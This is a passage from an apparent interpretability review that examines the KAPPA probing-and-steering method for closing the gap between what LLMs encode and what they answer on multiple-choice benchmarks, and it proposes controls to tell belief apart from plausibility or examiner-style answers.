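Models also give wrong answers when they have no reason to withhold the right one. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, investigated whether the activations contain the right answer in such cases. They trained two linear classifiers on the activations at the last token of the prompt, each with one output per option. The knowledge probe learned to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model would choose. They then edited the activations to make the two probes agree, a method they call KAPPA.

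The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with KAPPA applied at six layers. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes.

| Benchmark | Model | Knowledge probe | Model with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 78.1 | 68.8 |
| BBH, algorithmic reasoning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 |
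| GSM8K with four options | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

Park and colleagues conclude that many errors happen because the model fails to use knowledge it has. But the knowledge probe had almost no advantage over Llama on several tests of factual knowledge. It scored 0.2 points higher on ARC-Challenge and on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and slightly lower on the social sciences part.

The advantage was largest on benchmarks where a probe could learn patterns in the dataset. In about half of the BBQ questions, the right choice is that the answer can't be determined. Llama chose this option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on BBQ might learn to favour this option without finding any belief in the model. TruthfulQA has a similar weakness. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on a two-option version, and it was right 83% of the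 time without seeing the questions.

Transfer between datasets would be better evidence of knowledge, but it was mostly weak. In one of the successful transfers, from TruthfulQA to BBQ's age questions, KAPPA raised the agreement between the model's answer and the knowledge probe by 5.7 points. The datasets use different labels and numbers of options, so the transfer did not depend on particular letters, but it may have depended on a preference for cautious answers, which both datasets often reward.

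### The angle between the two probes

Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a small subspace of the residual stream. Park and colleagues measured the mean principal angle between the two probes' subspaces, which is 0° if they coincide and 90° if they are completely orthogonal. The angle was between 60° and 80° in the middle layers and close to 90° in the later ones. Random subspaces averaged about 88.7°. Benchmarks with larger angles also had more disagreement between the model and the knowledge probe. This correlation was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen2.5 7B, where it was not statistically significant.

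A large angle does not by itself mean that a model stores knowledge and its chosen answer separately. For example, if the first two entries of every activation are equal, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on those entries are at right angles but always give the same output. Entries in a real residual stream are also correlated, though not perfectly. Consistent with this, when Park and colleagues projected the activations onto the two subspaces, the results had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces.

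Noise in the probe weights can widen the angle too. A useful baseline would be the angle between two prediction probes trained on different halves of the data. If that angle is also 70°, noise alone could explain the angle between the knowledge and prediction probes.

### What the gain from alignment means

KAPPA makes the smallest edit that sets the prediction probe's outputs to a multiple α of the knowledge probe's outputs. Leaving out the constants, the formula is

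h′ = h + W_pred (W_predᵀ W_pred)⁻¹ (α W_knowᵀ h − W_predᵀ h)

where the columns of W_know and W_pred are the two probes' weight vectors. Suppose the knowledge probe gives carbon dioxide the highest output and the prediction probe gives oxygen the highest output. After the edit, the prediction probe also gives carbon dioxide the highest output. Park and colleagues set α to 10 when they edited several layers and to 30 when they edited one, so KAPPA amplifies the knowledge signal as well as aligning the two.

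KAPPA's edit depends on the question, which gives it an advantage over adding a fixed vector. On TruthfulQA, steering Llama with a difference of means raised accuracy to 62.3%, compared with 73.5% for KAPPA. The result is good evidence that the prediction subspace affects the model's choice.

KAPPA's accuracy gain is much weaker evidence that the model already believed the right answer. The knowledge probe was trained on the answer key, and KAPPA writes that probe's output into the part of the activation that controls the choice. Using the output of any accurate classifier might raise accuracy just as well. A good control would replace the knowledge probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the question and options. If KAPPA still works about as well, the gain doesn't depend on knowledge inside the model.

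This problem affects results less when the model answers without options, because it can't benefit from a habit of picking a certain kind of option. When Park and colleagues applied KAPPA to Qwen2.5 7B in this setting, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, hardly changed on BBQ and fell slightly on GSM8K. The TruthfulQA gain suggests that the edit can affect more than which option the model picks, but the gain is small.

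In KAPPA, Park and colleagues' knowledge probe found right answers that the model didn't give, while Lu's correctness directions agreed with the model's mistaken verdicts. These results don't necessarily conflict. Park and colleagues trained and tested their main probes on the same benchmark, where patterns specific to that dataset help, and compared them with the model's chosen answer, not its later verdict. A model might choose oxygen and then reject it when asked whether it is correct. Collecting both the answer and the verdict for the same questions would show how often this happens.

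### Belief, plausibility, expected answer or examiner's answer

A correctness score could still represent what the model believes, how plausible an option sounds, which answer the model expects to give, or which answer an examiner would mark as right. The table lists three prompts that would distinguish these readings. For each prompt, it shows which option should score highest under each reading if the model knows the facts and follows the instructions.

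| Prompt | Belief | Plausibility | Expected answer | Examiner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which metal conducts electricity best?" | Silver | Copper | Silver | Silver |
| "Answer the next question incorrectly", then the gas question | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide | A wrong gas | Carbon dioxide |
| "Answer as a 1990 school exam would have marked it. How many planets orbit the Sun?" | Eight | Unclear | Nine | Nine |

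The instructions have to come before the options, because later text can't affect the scores.

The expected-answer reading has the strongest evidence against it, at least for the feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That evidence may not apply to a probe's direction in another model, especially if the probe was trained on the model's own answers.

It is harder to rule out that the score measures plausibility rather than belief. The attention heads that Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku respond to whether a property fits an object, and Cox and colleagues suggested that their direction might represent plausibility. Simple word association probably doesn't explain Lu's results, because the judgement direction transferred between arithmetic and the names of actors. But a broader sense that an answer looks right would explain that transfer, and is hard to distinguish from a weak belief. The best test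 would be questions with a tempting wrong option, such as copper, that the model can reliably reject.

The least tested alternative is that the score tracks the answer an examiner would accept, rather than the one the model believes. This is especially plausible for exam questions, since the model has probably seen many exams with their answer keys. Besides the question about planets, one could test this with a question about which gas plants take in to make sugar, replacing one option with "carbon dioxide or nitrogen". This answer is true if "carbon dioxide" is, so the model should consider it at least as likely to be true, but an examiner would probably reject it as too vague. If it scored much lower than "carbon dioxide", that would suggest that the direction tracks acceptable exam answers.

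Even then, the score could represent a belief. A model that gives "nine" the highest score for the 1990 exam may believe that the exam requires that answer, while also believing that eight planets orbit the Sun. This fits the workshop paper's claim, which is about belief in the correctness of an answer choice. But the score would mislead a developer who wanted to know how many planets the model believes there are.
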